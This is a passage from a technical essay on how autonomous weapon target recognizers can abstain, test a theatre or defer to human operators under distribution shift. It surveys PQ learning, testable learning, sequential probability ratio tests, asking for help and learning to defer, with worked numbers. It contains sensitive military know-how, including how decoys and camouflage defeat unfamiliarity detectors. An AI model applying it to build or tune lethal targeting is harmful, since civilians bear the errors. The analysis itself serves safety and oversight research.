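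The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers under consideration and is the same in training and in the field. The true rule then agrees with h on every training image. If h were wrong on more than a share e of the field images that it still labels, the true rule would be a rival in step 2, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share e of the field images, so there are at most 1/e rounds.

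The field images are essential because, without them, an enemy who finds one object that the recognizer gets wrong can keep presenting it, for instance by mass-producing a decoy. Each copy looks normal by itself, and only the cluster of copies among the field images is suspicious. A military user would therefore need reconnaissance images from the theatre, taken with the weapon's type of sensor, but would not have to label them. The guarantee covers later images only if they come from the same distribution. In the version with an adversary, the system decides where to abstain after the adversary has chosen the images, so the guarantee does not cover vehicles that an enemy repaints after the reconnaissance flight.

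No theorem could put a fixed cap on abstention in the field. If the field has nothing in common with the training data, the only safe course may be to abstain every time. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore limit abstention on training-like images, and prove that

abstention in the field ≤ abstention on training-like images + total variation distance.

With 1% abstention on training-like images and a distance of 0.3, the system would abstain on at most 31% of field images. This guarantee suits a weapon better than the conformal bound because the shift makes the system hold fire more often without raising the limit on errors. Under the conformal bound, the same distance could add 30 percentage points of misses. However, the limit on errors, like set coverage, is a share of all field images, not of strikes.

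The amount of data is a much bigger obstacle. With n labelled training images and n unlabelled field images, the theorem sets

e = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most 2e in the field and abstention of at most e on training-like images. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. A linear rule that uses nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 images of each kind and δ at 5%, e is 9.9%, so the guarantee allows errors on nearly 20% of field images. Reducing that to 1% takes about 60 million images of each kind, and the VC dimension of a modern neural network is vastly greater than 10.

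A better algorithm could not remove this obstacle entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some types of classifier, the total rate of errors and abstentions cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas it can shrink as d/n when conditions stay the same. Cutting that total tenfold would therefore take about a hundred times as many images.

The theorem depends just as much on the assumption that the true rule is a temperature cut-off. A combine harvester with a hottest point of 90°C is above every cut-off that fits the training data, so the system classifies it as a tank instead of abstaining. The theorem does not cover this case, because no temperature cut-off can separate tanks from harvesters. With a richer type of classifier, a rule that also uses shape might give a different answer and make the system abstain, but that type would have a higher VC dimension and need more training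 images. If even the best available rule is wrong 1% of the time in both places, the lower bound on errors and abstentions is of the order of √0.01, or 10%.

*Beyond Perturbations* reports small-scale experiments in which a classifier trained on handwritten lower-case letters was tested on a mixture that included capitals. A version of Rejectron that ignores the labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. This resembles the out-of-library problem, although capitals are probably easier to tell from lower-case letters than one armoured vehicle is from another.

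Step 2 can also take too much computing time. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster method, which repeatedly finds regions where field images are far more common than training images and abstains there. The improvement is exponential for several types of classifier. However, the training data must follow a distribution with a convenient mathematical form, such as a bell curve, and it is not obvious that images of vehicles do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions.

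### Accepting or refusing a whole theatre

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) presents an algorithm that accepts or rejects the whole collection of field images instead of judging each image separately. It takes labelled training images and unlabelled field images. If it accepts the field images, it supplies a classifier whose error in the field is, with high probability, at most a chosen limit. If the field images have the same distribution as the training images, the algorithm must accept them with high probability.

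One test compares moments, which are the averages of measurements and of their products. Low-order moments determine the mean and variance of each measurement and the correlations between them. If any moment in the field differs too much from its value in training, the algorithm produces no classifier. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data therefore nearly agree in the field. The method works for types of classifier that polynomials can approximate closely from above and below.

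A testable learner can refuse a collection of images, which is much like withholding a weapon from a theatre. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review when the operating environment differs substantially from the approved one, but it does not define "substantially". A testable learner would give reviewers a procedure, which is to collect reconnaissance images, run the test, and keep the weapon out if the images fail. People would make this decision on the ground, with time to check it, and without depending on the confidence score of a recognizer in flight.

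The basic version could be far too strict, because it is only required to accept when the two distributions are identical. No theatre is identical to a test range, so harmless snow could be enough to make it refuse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cover a tolerant version, which must accept when the distributions are close. Another approach is to look only for shifts that harm the model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) develops a statistical test that does this, inspired mainly by Rejectron.

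Acceptance limits only the average error over the theatre, so, as with the green buses, the recognizer could be wrong about every vehicle in one small village unless reviewers knew to test that village separately.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for refusing a whole theatre yields one for abstaining image by image, and vice versa, although the first sounds much cruder. When a testable learner refuses a theatre, it has found some difference between training and field images. Their method amplifies that difference and divides the possible images into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only field images and uses the learner's classifier in regions that the learner accepts. Regions that contain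 almost only training images hardly matter in the field. In principle, then, a failed test for a whole theatre could be used to identify the conditions in which the weapon must hold fire.

Researchers already knew that PQ learning is computationally hard without assumptions about the training data, even for linear rules, and the equivalence means that the same is true of testable learning. Klivans, Patel and colleagues, however, find an efficient method for linear rules if the learner can request labels for examples of its choice before it sees the field data. A weapons programme could partly imitate this by staging the requested scenes on a test range.

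Recent work covers networks closer to those that recognizers use. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends testable learning to neural networks with any fixed number of layers. It still places mathematical conditions on the training distribution, and it proves a method fast in all respects only for networks with a single hidden layer.

None of these tests can detect a change in what the images mean. Suppose pickups make up 10% of the vehicles in both places and look the same, but are civilian in the training data and belong to a militia in the field. The images match perfectly, so the test passes. But any rule that treats all pickups alike is wrong about them in one place or the other, so its error rates in the two places add up to at least 10%. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan call the smallest possible sum λ and prove that no testable learner can guarantee an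 error much below the order of λ. If the pickups are instead militia vehicles in the training data and civilian ones in the field, the weapon attacks civilians.

Even so, testing a theatre in advance is the most practical idea here for a military today. A crude comparison of field and training images, even without a formal guarantee, could still show that half the field images were taken from an angle that nobody tested. Militaries already have a review process for acting on the result.

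### Limits on detecting the unfamiliar

A simpler plan is to give the weapon a detector that recognizes unfamiliar objects and makes it hold fire. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a system can learn such a detector from familiar examples alone. The researchers prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and in some cases even if they cannot. They conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere. Their theory is more favourable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style.

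*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that whether a detector can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones depends on the gap between them. If we know only that the two kinds do not overlap, no method works in general, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. If at least a fixed distance separates them, a detector can learn to tell them apart, but we can't say in advance how many examples it will need. We can if the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size.

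For a weapon, the distance would have to exist in the sensor's measurements. In Turnbaugh's radar data, unknown vehicles occupied the same regions as known ones, so there was no gap between them. Camouflage and decoys are meant to remove any gap that does exist.

A detector that reduces each image to one number can also miss a change in the kind of images it receives. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, there are always other distributions that produce exactly the same spread of numbers as the training data. A test that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images would flag only 5% of images from such a distribution. The top softmax probability is one such number, which is why the system can accept a harvester as a tank. Using several numbers lets the detector catch some of these distributions, but the same argument applies to any summary that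 discards part of the image.

A detector that adjusts its own threshold in the field may also set it wrongly. Suppose the share of images with high unfamiliarity scores doubles. If fog has raised the scores of ordinary vehicles, the threshold should rise, but if a new type of vehicle has arrived, it should not. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that when the unlabelled data look the same in both situations, any method without labels sets the threshold the same way in both and must do badly in one. The paper's own method keeps false alarms within their limit but misses some unfamiliar objects. The paper calls this the only safe direction, but for a weapon, missing an unfamiliar object is worse than a false alarm.

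*Learning to Test* (2026), which studies instability in changing systems, gives the general reason for these limits. Two systems can behave identically in every condition that the labelled data cover and differently elsewhere. If the only field data are unlabelled inputs, both systems produce the same evidence, so a test that wrongly rejects the safe one at most 5% of the time will catch the unsafe one at most 5% of the time. The test can do better only with an assumption that links the labelled conditions to the field. PQ learning assumes that the true rule belongs to a known type and does not change, and it abstains wherever that assumption allows more than one label.

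The table sets out what each method would require of a military user.

| Method | Assumption | Promise | Military obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, uncorrected | A known limit on the distance between calibration and field data | Set coverage falls by no more than that distance | Nobody can measure the distance in the field |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Known density ratio, unchanged labels, no entirely new kinds of image | Full set coverage | The ratio is very hard to estimate for camera images, and enemies introduce new equipment |
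| Adaptive conformal inference | The true label after every case | Miss rate close to the target in the long run | Few labels, too few engagements, and learning only after a false engagement |
| PQ learning | Unlabelled field images and a fixed true rule of a known type | Few errors in the field and little abstention on training-like images | Enormous data needs, and an enemy that can change after the survey |
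| Testable learning | Unlabelled field images, a suitable type of rule and a convenient training distribution | Low average error in any theatre that passes | Harmless changes can cause refusal, and changes in meaning can pass |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | A clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar objects caught, given enough familiar examples | Camouflage and decoys close the gap |

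## Repeated looks and actions that cannot be undone

The chance of an error during a mission can be much higher than the error rate per object. If a drone has a 0.1% chance of striking each non-target it meets, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing 500 of them without a strike is 0.999 to the power 500, or 61%. Unless it finds a tank first, it strikes a non-target in the other 39% of missions.

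To keep the risk of any error over 500 non-targets to 1%, the chance of error per object has to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 149,000 error-free trials, compared with 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. If errors cluster, for instance because low sun makes the recognizer less accurate one evening, fewer missions go wrong, but every drone launched that evening may make the same mistake.

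Extra looks at one object can also add risk. Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, gives the standard formula for the chance of detecting a target in n independent glimpses:

1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − gₙ),

where each g is the chance of detection on one glimpse. The same arithmetic applies to false engagements if a weapon may fire as soon as any single look passes the cut-off. With a 0.1% chance of error per look, ten looks at each bus raise the chance of striking that bus to 1%, and the chance of striking at least one of 500 buses to 99%. A weapon that looks more than once therefore needs a rule for combining what it sees.

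### Waiting for more evidence

The classic rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It treats abstention as temporary. After each look, the system multiplies the likelihood ratios so far and compares the product with two boundaries, which Koch, Haschke and Malone (2004), in *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, give as

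A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Here α is the chance of calling a non-target a target, and β is the chance of calling a target a non-target. The system declares a target if the product reaches A and a non-target if it falls to B. Otherwise, it takes another look. When the looks are independent, this test needs fewer of them on average than any other test with the same error rates. The formulas are approximate because the product usually overshoots a boundary.

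With α at 0.05% and β at 5%, the upper boundary A is 1,900 and the lower boundary B is about 1/20. A is close to the 1,881 that Chow's rule required in Charles Trumbull's school-bus example. The weapon there could never fire, because one "armoured vehicle" label had a likelihood ratio of only 9.9. Three such labels in a row give a combined ratio of 970, which is still too low, but four give 9,606. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, the probability of a real target is then 99.8%. The opposite label has a ratio of 0.01/0.90, or 1/90. On the first look this is below B, so it rules the vehicle out. Later it cancels about two "armoured vehicle" labels.

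If the weapon fires only when its first four looks all give that label, it strikes one bus in 10,000. Over 500 buses, the chance of striking at least one is still 4.9%, so a weapon can satisfy Chow's rule on every strike and still have a mission risk that a commander might reject.

### Looks that repeat the same mistake

These figures assume independent looks, but a roof rack that looks like a turret in one frame probably still does in the next.

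Suppose that after one wrong label a bus has a 90% chance of getting the same wrong label on the next look, while an armoured vehicle still gets the right label 99% of the time. The second label then has a ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, instead of 9.9. The ratios for four labels in a row multiply to only 13, which makes the probability of a real target 41%. Reaching a combined ratio of 1,881 would take 57 labels in a row, and no number of looks would be enough if the mistake always repeated.

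A drone can make its looks less alike by flying to the other side of the vehicle or using a second sensor. Laine found evidence that recognition may improve when correlation within and between radar sensors is lower. But flying there takes time, and the vehicle may drive off.

Koch and colleagues built the dependence into the test. Their system used microphones to identify three kinds of moving target. They calculated the ratio for each new observation given the previous one, as with the 1.1 above. This still missed some of the dependence, so they compared how much the total evidence varied in real recordings with how much it varied in simulations of their model. They multiplied the logarithms of both boundaries by the ratio of real to simulated variation, which was 4, 6 and 5 for the three targets. For a drone whose labels have a ratio of 9.9, a factor of 4 would raise the requirement from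 four labels in a row to 14, and a factor of 6 to 20.

*Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, 2006) considers Bayesian networks, which can represent how measurements depend on one another. A full network might be too slow for an engagement, so the paper investigates combining several small ones that run in parallel.

The Sandia system also had to handle unknown sounds. It scored each sound by its Mahalanobis distance from a target's template, but a likelihood ratio also needs a model of everything that is not the target. Nobody can record every possible sound, so the researchers used a worst case instead. For two targets, this was the most similar known non-target. For the third, it was an imaginary source whose scores differed from the target's by three standard deviations on average. They reasoned that errors on anything closer than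 the chosen difference would have no practical consequence. That may be true for a sensor that reports traffic, but a weapon's test needs to catch a bus that closely resembles a target.

On clean recordings, each with one sound source and more than 30 observations, the measured error rates were generally close to or below the design limits. Two of the targets sounded alike, and the system often made no decision about them when it had to be very confident.

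A recording can also end before the evidence reaches either boundary. Koch and colleagues then move the boundaries together until one meets the evidence, and report the confidence level for those new boundaries, which can be as low as 50%. This gives an analyst a best guess, but a weapon should not accept weaker evidence because its battery is running out. If the evidence is still between the original boundaries when the drone's flight ends, the drone should hold fire.

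### Repeated looks at military targets

More looks can improve recognition of known vehicles while making it harder to recognize others as unknown. In the radar tests that Turnbaugh reports, Mark Friend's distance method averaged its scores over looks taken one degree apart. Going from one look to ten raised accuracy on known vehicles from about 95% to 98%, but the share of unknown vehicles it recognized as unknown fell from 70% to 59% on one radar channel and to 62% on the other.

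On one channel, ten looks let Turnbaugh's own system catch 95% of unknown vehicles instead of 66%. The system also stopped confusing hostile vehicles with friendly or neutral ones, and it labelled 69% of vehicles instead of 55%. These results are for the radar angles used in training, so they do not show whether extra looks would help at other angles.

*Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (Albrecht, 2005) covers target identification with several sensor looks, the option to withhold a label, and objects missing from the training data. It extends Laine's method, which sets limits on errors and searches for cut-offs that satisfy them. Kim explains that Laine's search maximizes the probability of a true positive divided by the expected time to reach a decision. Waiting therefore lowers the score directly, while errors matter only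 if they exceed a limit.

Albrecht compared two recognition methods. One matches observations to stored templates, and the other, a hidden Markov model, treats successive looks as a linked sequence. The experiments varied the mix of targets and non-targets, the correlation between looks, and the error in estimating which way a target was facing. In some settings, the hidden Markov model met all the limits with 25% of the possible threshold combinations, compared with 1% for the template recognizer.

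With a larger workable region, cut-offs are more likely to meet the limits even if they are slightly wrong, which matters because nobody can tune them perfectly for a battlefield. But the larger region doesn't mean that the first recognizer makes one twenty-fifth as many errors, or show that the same cut-offs would still meet the limits in conditions the experiments didn't cover.

### Stopping partway through a task

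Taking another look usually leaves the vehicle as it was, but an action changes what the system will face next. A drone that turns towards a truck may lose sight of the road, and a small steering error can put it in a position that never occurred in training.

*Learning When to Stop*, from May 2026, extends PQ learning, which abstains where the training data leaves more than one possible answer, to sequences of actions. Goel and colleagues start with recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment. They also have recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these show only the situations, as dashcam footage shows the road without the steering commands. In the simplest version, the method works as follows:

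1. Find all the candidate policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, that match the expert's actions in training.
2. Pick one of them to control the system.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the others as validators.
4. Follow the chosen policy while every validator agrees with its next action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The group can be small because of a symmetry argument. If someone draws 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool, the challenger has at most a 1% chance of disagreeing with the policy in control before any validator does. A result from game theory extends this bound to any challenger, including the expert's own unknown policy, if the validators are drawn in the right way. The system therefore usually stops before its actions depart from the expert's.

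The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, the system rarely stops in the training environment and, in the new one, incurs little more cost than the expert would until it stops. Reducing the limits on stopping and on extra cost tenfold takes about a hundred times as many recorded runs. Longer tasks do not by themselves require more runs, as long as the total cost of a run has a fixed maximum. If the earlier PQ algorithm were applied separately at every step, the number of runs required would grow with the square of the task's length.

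For a weapon, the second set of recordings would have to show an expert pilot flying similar missions over the actual theatre. Such recordings would be hard to get before a first deployment, and they would not cover tactics the enemy adopts afterwards.

The basic guarantee also does not account for anything that goes wrong after the system stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, trained on dry roads, that pulls over in a blizzard. A drone that stops following its policy cannot pull over. It is still in the air with a live warhead, and it needs another policy for getting away that works in the same unfamiliar conditions. While the drone is still searching, it may only need to keep flying. In the last second of a dive, stopping may be impossible or may send the warhead into whatever lies beyond the target.

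A second version of the guarantee does count later costs, but it assumes that the expert takes over immediately. The experiment used this version with a simulated lunar lander, whose controller was trained without wind and tested with a wind blowing to the right and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the researchers used 30 recordings from each environment and chose three validators by a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. With a suitable threshold, the system handed over control often in the wind and almost never without it. As they raised the threshold, it handed over later and less often, and the average cost rose towards that of never handing over. These results depended on having an expert ready to land the craft, which would have crashed if the controller had stopped in mid-air.

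### Asking before acting

A robot can also ask a person about a single decision and then carry on by itself. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which the US Office of Naval Research helped fund, introduced a planner called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave may see one metal bowl and one plastic one, and should ask which one to use.

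For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest score the model gave to any correct step in each task. Its guarantee then covers the whole task instead of each step separately, and a weapon's guarantee would likewise have to cover a whole mission. But each calibration case would then be a whole mission, so an error level of 0.1% would require at least 999 calibration missions.

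KnowNo treats a question as a demand on a person's time, and assumes that the person answers correctly while the robot waits. A minute's wait does little harm when the robot is choosing between bowls on a counter, because the bowls will still be there. If a weapon waits that long for an answer about a truck, the truck may have reached a village.

KnowNo's threshold stays fixed, so it does not ask less often as it receives answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), a later theoretical paper, addresses this with a system that can consult a mentor at each step and should need to do so less and less often. The system aims to maximize the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, the same multiplication that turned 0.1% per vehicle into 39% per mission.

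Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to systems that must also do their task well. They use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to explain why some outside help or extra assumption is necessary. In it, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A system that learns by trial and error may discover which action is bad only by taking it, when it is too late to switch. They give autonomous weapons as one example of a system that should not try every possible behaviour.

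Their algorithm compares each new situation with earlier ones in which the mentor recommended the action the system proposes. If the nearest one is more than a chosen distance away, the system asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, except on a random share of steps, when it still asks in order to learn. The proof assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. Specifically, it assumes that if the system copies the mentor's action from one situation to another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two situations.

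Under this and some standard assumptions, the total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the task gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the system asks the mentor, though both can fall very slowly. If nine measurements describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power 0.95. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 366 questions in 500 steps, or 500,000 in a million. The bound on extra risk shrinks as T to the power −1/20, so halving it takes about a million times as many steps. A particular system might do much better than these worst-case bounds, but the bounds offer little assurance for a single flight.

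The similarity assumption is also hard to meet in war, where a farmer's pickup can look just like a militia's and a good decoy can look just like a real target. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better description of the situation would place such cases far apart, but a camera may not provide the information needed to distinguish them. They also report that without the assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general, even with a mentor.

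Their model penalises only the number of questions. The mentor answers each one before the system acts, and nothing changes in the meantime. Suppose a drone dives at 50 metres per second, needs 100 metres to pull out, and waits 10 seconds for an operator's reply. It must ask at least 600 metres from the target, because it covers 500 metres while waiting. Its clearest images come after that, when the reply to a new question would arrive too late for it to pull out.

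A weapon of this kind should therefore get any permission it needs while a reply can still reach it. After that, new evidence should only be able to cancel the strike. This rule suits a drone because if it spares a tank it may get another chance, but it cannot undo a strike on a bus. It does not suit a ship's gun facing an incoming missile, because holding fire could let the missile hit the ship.

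## Handing the decision to a human operator

Asking an operator helps only if the operator is more likely than the weapon to get the case right. A plain threshold doesn't take this into account, so the weapon decides every case with a high score itself, even if an operator would have spotted the mistake at once. Learning to defer compares how likely the operator and the weapon are to be right in each case.

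Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Their example is a skin cancer model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should give its own answer despite its low confidence. They also prove that the ordinary reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's loss is the same on every case. Chow's rule sets a single penalty for abstaining, so using it amounts to assuming that the operator is equally good at every case.

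### The rule for handing over

Let r be 1 if the system hands a case over and 0 if it keeps it. The terms "machine wrong" and "operator wrong" are 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The joint loss is

E[(1 − r) × machine wrong + r × operator wrong],

which is the error rate of the machine and the operator working together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this loss is lowest when the system hands over every case for which

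chance that the operator is right ≥ probability of the most likely label.

The model gave the drone's murky image a 0.55 probability of showing a tank. The system should hand the image over if operators get 80% of such images right, but keep it if fog lowers their accuracy to 50%. The rule can also hand over an image on which the model is fairly sure, say at 0.95, if operators get 98% of such images right. To save operators' time, designers can add a penalty for each handover. With a penalty of 0.05, the system would keep that last image.

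For a weapon this rule has a serious gap, because it offers only two options: use the machine's label or use the operator's. A weapon can also hold fire. Suppose again that a false engagement carries a loss E of 100 and a missed target a loss M of 1, and that the object is a permitted target with probability p. The expected losses are

- engage: (1 − p) × E
- hold fire: p × M
- ask: (1 − p) × f × E + p × g × M + c

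where f is the chance that the operator approves a strike on a non-target, g is the chance that the operator refuses a real target, and c is the cost of asking.

With p at 0.9, engaging has an expected loss of 10 and holding fire 0.9. If f and g are both 5%, asking has an expected loss of about 0.55 plus c, so it is the best option when c is small. If the operator is hurried and both rates rise to 20%, asking has an expected loss of 2.18 plus c, and the weapon should hold fire. Under the two-option rule, the weapon would compare the operator's 80% chance of being right with its own 90%, keep the decision, and strike, with an expected loss of 10. Even if c is zero, asking beats holding fire here only if the operator errs on fewer than about 8% of cases.

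Mozannar and Sontag's method also allows different losses for different errors, so engineers could add holding fire as another action with its own loss. They would then have to choose the weights E and M, which officers find hard to agree on.

### Training the system to choose

Madras and colleagues give two training methods. The simpler one sets two thresholds on an existing classifier's score. The system outputs "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes the case to a person when the score falls between them. The other method trains a network to output both a label and a probability of deferring. Training minimizes the expected loss of the whole system, so the network can adapt to a person who is good at some kinds of case and bad at others.

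Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's list of labels. If q stands for the softmax outputs over this longer list, the training loss for one case is

−ln q(true label) − [operator right] × ln q(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the operator labelled the case correctly and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for finding the right label. The other rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the operator got right. The loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it leads to the best rule above.

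At that minimum, if the operator is right with probability s, each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + s, and the "defer" output is s/(1 + s). For the murky image with s at 0.8, the outputs are 0.31 for "tank", 0.22 for "truck", 0.03 for everything else and 0.44 for "defer". The "defer" output is the largest, so the system hands the decision to the operator.

Training the recognizer first and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the operator's can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the data contain two groups and the expert labels one of them perfectly. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither well. If it is trained together with the rule for deferring, it can defer on the expert's group and learn the other properly. Joint training might help a small drone with limited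 computing power in the same way.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this loss can produce impossible estimates of the operator's chance of being right. An engineer calculates the estimate by dividing the "defer" output by 1 minus itself. An output of 0.44 gives 0.8, but an output of 0.6 gives 1.5, which is not a probability. In their test on 10,000 small photographs, with a simulated expert, 3,940 of the estimates were above 1. Their remedy uses a separate yes-or-no output for each label and another for whether the expert is right, so that no estimate can exceed 1. The original method's average calibration error for the expert was 7.58%, even with the impossible values capped at 1. The new method reduced it to 3.01% without loss of accuracy.

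The flaw matters little under the two-option rule as long as the system chooses the right option. A weapon that weighs asking the operator against holding fire needs the actual probability that the operator is right, and an estimate capped at 100% would make the operator look infallible.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also points out that several of these losses lack a guarantee for networks of limited size. Minimizing such a loss may not produce a network that, together with the experts, labels every case correctly, even when a network of that size could.

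### Operators who tire, leave or change

These methods assume that an operator is as good at the end of a shift as at the start. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's at that point in the session. The system learns from training data how the expert's accuracy usually changes during a session, and receives feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were correct.

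Mou and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session as it had for three real people. In the simulation of the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, the whole system was 93.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% for ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed that person's 200 actual answers instead, the gain was 3.8 percentage points, though this figure is imprecise because there were so few answers.

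Withholding all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because the expert's decline followed the pattern in the training data. A tired operator under fire may not follow any pattern engineers have recorded, and feedback would then matter more. But the system learns about the expert only from cases it defers. As Mou and colleagues note, if it stops deferring to a tired person, it cannot detect that the person has recovered.

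Deferring also uses up attention that a later case may need. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as rising during a warm-up and then falling as they handle more cases. The system plans over a whole session, with upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. It beat earlier methods on four image collections, but the people were simulated, and their fatigue depended only on the cases they handled. An operator may also become less alert while watching an uneventful video feed for six hours.

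Other researchers let the set of available experts change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that learns during use which available expert suits each case. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026), experts can leave, return or join, and one expert's answer also updates the estimates for experts the system did not ask. These updates could help a unit that divides questions among several operators, provided the operators' errors are related.

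Records of expert answers are often incomplete. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that learns from partial records and limits each expert's workload. The paper's own approach uses conformal prediction to decide when to defer and needs no special training. All these methods can make better use of scarce operators, but if no operator is available, the weapon falls back on the default its designer chose.

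### What the operator sees

An operator may also answer differently because a machine deferred the decision. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this by asking 198 people recruited online to decide whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, half of which the model would have labelled correctly.

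For 20 of the photographs, the participants received no information about the model. For another 20 they learned only that the model had deferred, for another 20 only its prediction, and for the rest both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they knew only of the deferral. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the news of the deferral made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

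Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy on average. On photographs that the model had mislabelled, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other conditions. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, because people already tended to get the model's easy cases right. For a weapon, this is a reason to show the operator the image and say that the recognizer is unsure, without including its guess, such as "probably a tank".

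The study also shows why an operator's average accuracy can mislead. Volunteers who labelled the full collection agreed with the consensus label about 96% of the time, but participants in the experiment were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two groups were different people and the experimenters had chosen a balanced set. Still, the images that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too. If a weapon refers its hardest cases to an operator who scored 95% on a test, its designers should not assume the operator will be 95% accurate on those cases.

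Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in a study of 259 hospital clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked the clinicians to treat patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the system would withhold its prediction.

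| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. Among those who had used similar tools before, the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that training might help.

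Whether this bias would make a weapon safer depends on which question the operator is asked. If the system defers on "is this a tank?", an operator who leans towards "no" will spare more vehicles. If it labels the vehicle a tank and defers on "are there people nearby?", the same bias could get those people killed. One remedy would be to defer the whole decision whenever any part of it is in doubt.

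### Over-reliance in the military

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either would change how often an operator working with a recognizer is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the two tendencies at the United States Military Academy and among the general public, describes both as insufficiently tested in military decision aids. It gives reasons to expect more automation bias among officers, who are under pressure to decide quickly and, on average, may not have enough training in AI to understand its risks.

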